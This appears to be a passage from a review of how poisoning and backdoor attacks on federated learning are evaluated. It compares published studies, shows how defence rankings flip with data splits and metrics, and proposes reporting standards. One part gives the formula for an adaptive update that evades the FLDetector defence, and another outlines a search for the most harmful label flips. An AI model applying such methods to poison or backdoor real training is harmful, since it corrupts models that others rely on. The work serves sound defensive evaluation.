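The same reasoning can be used to check published results. An attacker with ten clients can let five of them behave honestly, so its best attack does at least as much harm as the best attack using only the other five. Yet in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, attack success often fell as the share of malicious clients rose. Some of these drops may be due to chance, and the rest would mean the experiments did not use the best attack available at the higher share.

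Random selection occasionally puts three malicious clients in the same five-client round, which gives them a majority. A test that puts exactly one malicious client in every round doesn't cover this case, even though the attacker never misses a round.

### How one change can reverse a ranking

Zhang and colleagues' results on MNIST with FedSGD show how much the data split matters. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over seven targeted attacks, six of them backdoors. SignGuard groups updates by their patterns of positive and negative signs and keeps the largest group.

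| Defence | Similar data | Heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|
| SignGuard | 10.0 | 54.9 |
| Krum | 11.7 | 39.0 |
| FLTrust | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| FoolsGold | 58.4 | 21.7 |
| Plain averaging | 77.7 | 62.5 |

The ranking of the four defences almost exactly reverses between similar and heterogeneous data. SignGuard goes from best to worst, while FoolsGold moves from last to a close second. However, FoolsGold's low attack success rate on heterogeneous data came with a large loss of accuracy, which was 62.4% compared with 94.7% for plain averaging.

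The word "heterogeneous" can also describe very different splits. In their later study, Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST with a Dirichlet split and with Fang and colleagues' method, which sorts clients into one group per class and gives each group extra examples of that class. In the most uneven version of each split, the same attack reduced accuracy by 27 points for the Dirichlet split (from 86% to 59%) and by 9 points for the grouped one (from 84% to 75%).

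Plain averaging may go from last place to first when the attacker's capabilities change. It has no protection against a Byzantine client, but it gave the highest accuracy in Peng and colleagues' test in which attackers could only change labels and each client held one class.

Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results appear to show another reversal of this kind. FLTrust did better than Krum against model poisoning, with 72.0% accuracy to Krum's 60.2%, but worse against the seven targeted attacks, which had a success rate of 46.3% against FLTrust and 9.0% against Krum. The attacker's access, the attacker's goal and the measure all differ between the two sets of results, so we can't tell which one caused the reversal.

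The same runs can rank defences in the opposite order when the measure changes. Under the same seven attacks on CIFAR-10, RFA, a rule that uses a geometric median, had the highest accuracy at 75.5%, but the attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time. Krum's accuracy was only 61.8%, but it held the success rate to 9.0%.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two measures into one score for each defence:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + 1 - \text{attack success rate}$$

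A perfect defence scores 2. A defence that keeps all its accuracy but lets 30% of attacks succeed scores 1.7, and so does one that loses a fifth of its accuracy and lets 10% succeed. A mail provider might strongly prefer one of these to the other, so the separate figures for accuracy and attack success are more useful than the sum.

Source-class recall and the attack success rate can rank two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose attack A lowers recall on dogs to 50% and makes the model classify 20% of dogs as cats, while attack B lowers recall to 60% and makes the model classify 35% of dogs as cats. Attack A is stronger by recall, but attack B is stronger by success rate.

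The choice of class pair matters just as much. On Fashion-MNIST with a malicious share of 30%, BoTPA's relative gain is 25.3% on its median pair and 130.9% on its best pair. A new attack with a relative gain of 60% on its median pair would look more than twice as good as BoTPA if compared with BoTPA's median pair, but less than half as good if compared with its best pair.

The ranking of attacks can also depend on when success is measured. Suppose that, over the last ten rounds, one attack succeeds 20% of the time in the first nine and 80% in the final one, while another succeeds 40% of the time in every round. The first attack ranks higher if only the final round is counted (80% to 40%), but lower if all ten are averaged (26% to 40%).

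*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* reports the mean and standard deviation of the success rate over the last 10% of rounds. The standard deviations were especially large on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST, Texas100 and Purchase.

Averaging over the rounds of one training run can't replace repeating the run. All rounds of a run share the same malicious clients, and neighbouring rounds have similar models, so ten rounds provide much less information than ten runs. A provider that releases only the final model also needs to know how bad that model could be, and the best way to find out is to repeat the whole training run and look at the spread of final results.

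### The main studies side by side

The next table groups the main experiments by the conditions that must match for a fair comparison. Its last column lists the comparisons each experiment supports. No two rows are known to match on every condition, so figures from different rows can't be used to rank methods.

| Study | Goal and main measure | Access and knowledge | Malicious clients | Data split | What can be compared |
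|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues | One class to another; source-class recall | Labels; no knowledge of the model | 1 to 25 of 50, with five clients per round | Similar | Malicious shares, for the same class pair |
| Fung and colleagues | One class to another; success rate | Any update; sees the global model | 1 to 990, beside ten honest clients | From one class per client to similar | FoolsGold and general robust rules, for the same number of sybils |
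| Jebreel and colleagues | One class to another; success rate, recall and accuracy | Labels | 0% to 50% | From similar to one class per client | LFighter and other defences, on the same split |
| Sun and colleagues | One class to another; success rate | Labels, some fractional; malicious clients' pooled data | 5% to 30% of 10 or 20 | Similar; Dirichlet 0.5 and 1 | Plain and boosted flips, on the same class pair |
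| Sameera and colleagues | One class to another; source-class recall | Labels | 5% to 25% of 50, joining after the safe rounds | Dirichlet 0.5 | GShield and four other defences, on the same dataset |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | One class to another; success rate | Labels | 0 to 10 of 10, all in every round | Very uneven | Runs with and without an attack, but not malicious shares |
| Peng and colleagues | All classes; accuracy | Labels | 1 to 3 of 10, all in every round | From similar to one class per client | Mean and robust rules, for accuracy only |
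| Rahman and colleagues | All classes; accuracy | Labels | 40% of 20 or 100 | Similar; Dirichlet 1 | AntiFLipper and other defences, for accuracy only |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | All classes; best accuracy in any round | Labels and extra examples, or any update | About 0.1% or 0.01% | Heterogeneous | Averaging and robust rules, for untargeted attacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mixed; accuracy and success rate | From labels to any update | Apparently 48% or 20%, all in every round | Similar; Dirichlet 0.5 | Defences against the same attack, algorithm and split |

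Perifanis and Pavlidis's results for different proportions of malicious clients cannot be fairly compared with each other, because each proportion comes with a different draw of clients, who hold a different share of the circles.

Studies with different setups can still agree on whether a defence works. Jebreel et al. and Rahman et al. flipped labels in different ways, but both found that FoolsGold failed on evenly split MNIST. Their agreement makes it less likely that either result was an accident, though it doesn't show how badly FoolsGold would fail in another federation.

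### Worst-case or realistic tests

Researchers also disagree about whether to test under the strongest attack anyone can devise or under conditions like those of a working federation.

The case for worst-case testing is that saying a defence works is a claim about every attack within some limits, so a single counterexample refutes it. Khan and colleagues demonstrate this on FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its previous one and the change in the global model. It removes clients whose real updates keep differing from the predictions. In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector found every malicious client and removed no honest ones.

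Khan and colleagues then designed an attacker that calculates the same prediction $\hat u$ and sends

$$\tilde u = \hat u + \bar r\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

where $d$ is a harmful direction and $\bar r$ is the average distance between clients' predicted and real updates. The malicious update is then no further from its prediction than an ordinary client's would be. In all but one of the combinations of dataset, algorithm and malicious share that they tested, at least some malicious clients escaped detection. FLDetector also removed honest clients in many of these tests. On FEMNIST it missed every malicious client, but it had already done so against a standard attack, so that case owes nothing to the new one.

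Unlike a label flipper, such as a user who mislabels email with a spam button, this attacker can choose its update freely. The experiment therefore refutes the general claim about FLDetector but leaves open whether false labels would evade it.

Defending against the strongest attacker can also reduce accuracy more than a realistic attack would. When Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data with 1,000 clients and no attack, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum only 46.9%.

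Realistic testing matters because test conditions often determine whether an attack does any damage. In their later study, Khan and colleagues simulated training a language model on posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users per round. A strong model poisoning attack did serious damage when 20% of users were malicious, which would require more than 60,000 devices. Below 2%, it had no effect, even though the server used plain averaging.

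*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* makes a similar point about participation. If the server selects ten of 100 clients at random in each round, an attacker would have to control at least 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four malicious clients in a round. Placing four attackers in every round therefore gives the attacker far more power than controlling 40% of the clients would.

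However, assumptions presented as realistic can be too favourable to the defender. The same paper calculates that an attack lasting five rounds has only a 0.001% chance when the server selects 10% of clients per round. This is the chance that one particular client is selected five times in a row. If the attacker controls ten of the 100 clients, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

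Which attacks are realistic also depends on the federation. In their 2023 review, Khan and colleagues accept that attacking very large systems such as Gboard takes substantial resources, but point to the many smaller applications that people can build with public federated-learning software. In those applications, an attacker might tamper with the network connection instead of breaking into devices. In a federation of ten hospitals, a single hospital is 10% of the members, which already exceeds the 2% threshold from the Stack Overflow experiment. That threshold also describes overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how small a share of members could affect one rare class.

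For label flipping, an experimenter can largely meet both demands by limiting the attacker to changing labels on a plausible share of clients, then searching for the most harmful way to use that access. The search could cover every class pair, different fractions of relabelled examples and decoy flips meant to mislead the defence. It wouldn't prove a defence safe, because a more harmful choice of labels might still exist, but it would test the defence against a realistic attacker much harder than the fixed flips used so far.

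### What a paper should report

Much of the information needed for a fair comparison takes little work to provide. For instance, a single unattacked run gives the clean confusion rates for all 90 ordered pairs of ten classes. Attacking all 90 pairs takes more compute, since repeating each attack ten times requires 900 training runs for each combination of defence and malicious share. A random sample of pairs would require fewer runs and still be better than a few pairs picked by the researchers.

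Repeated runs matter because many of the reported differences are small. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of 2.9 points, which is about as large as BoTPA's gains at a malicious share of 10%.

A paper on source-to-target flipping should report:

- **Goal and labels:** the source class, the target class and exactly which labels the attacker changes.
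- **Measures:** the attack success rate, source-class recall and the recall of every other class.
- **Clean results:** accuracy and clean confusion rates without an attack, separately for each defence.
- **Class pairs:** results for all pairs or a random sample, with the median and the range. A best pair should appear only next to these.
- **Access and knowledge:** what the attacker and the server can each see and change, and whether the attacker adapted to the defence.
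- **Clients:** the malicious share, the share of source-class examples that malicious clients hold, and how the server selects clients for each round.
- **Data and code:** the method and parameter used to split the data, the training algorithm, and the software.
- **Spread:** the final-round result and the average over the last rounds, with the variation across complete runs that each draw new malicious clients.
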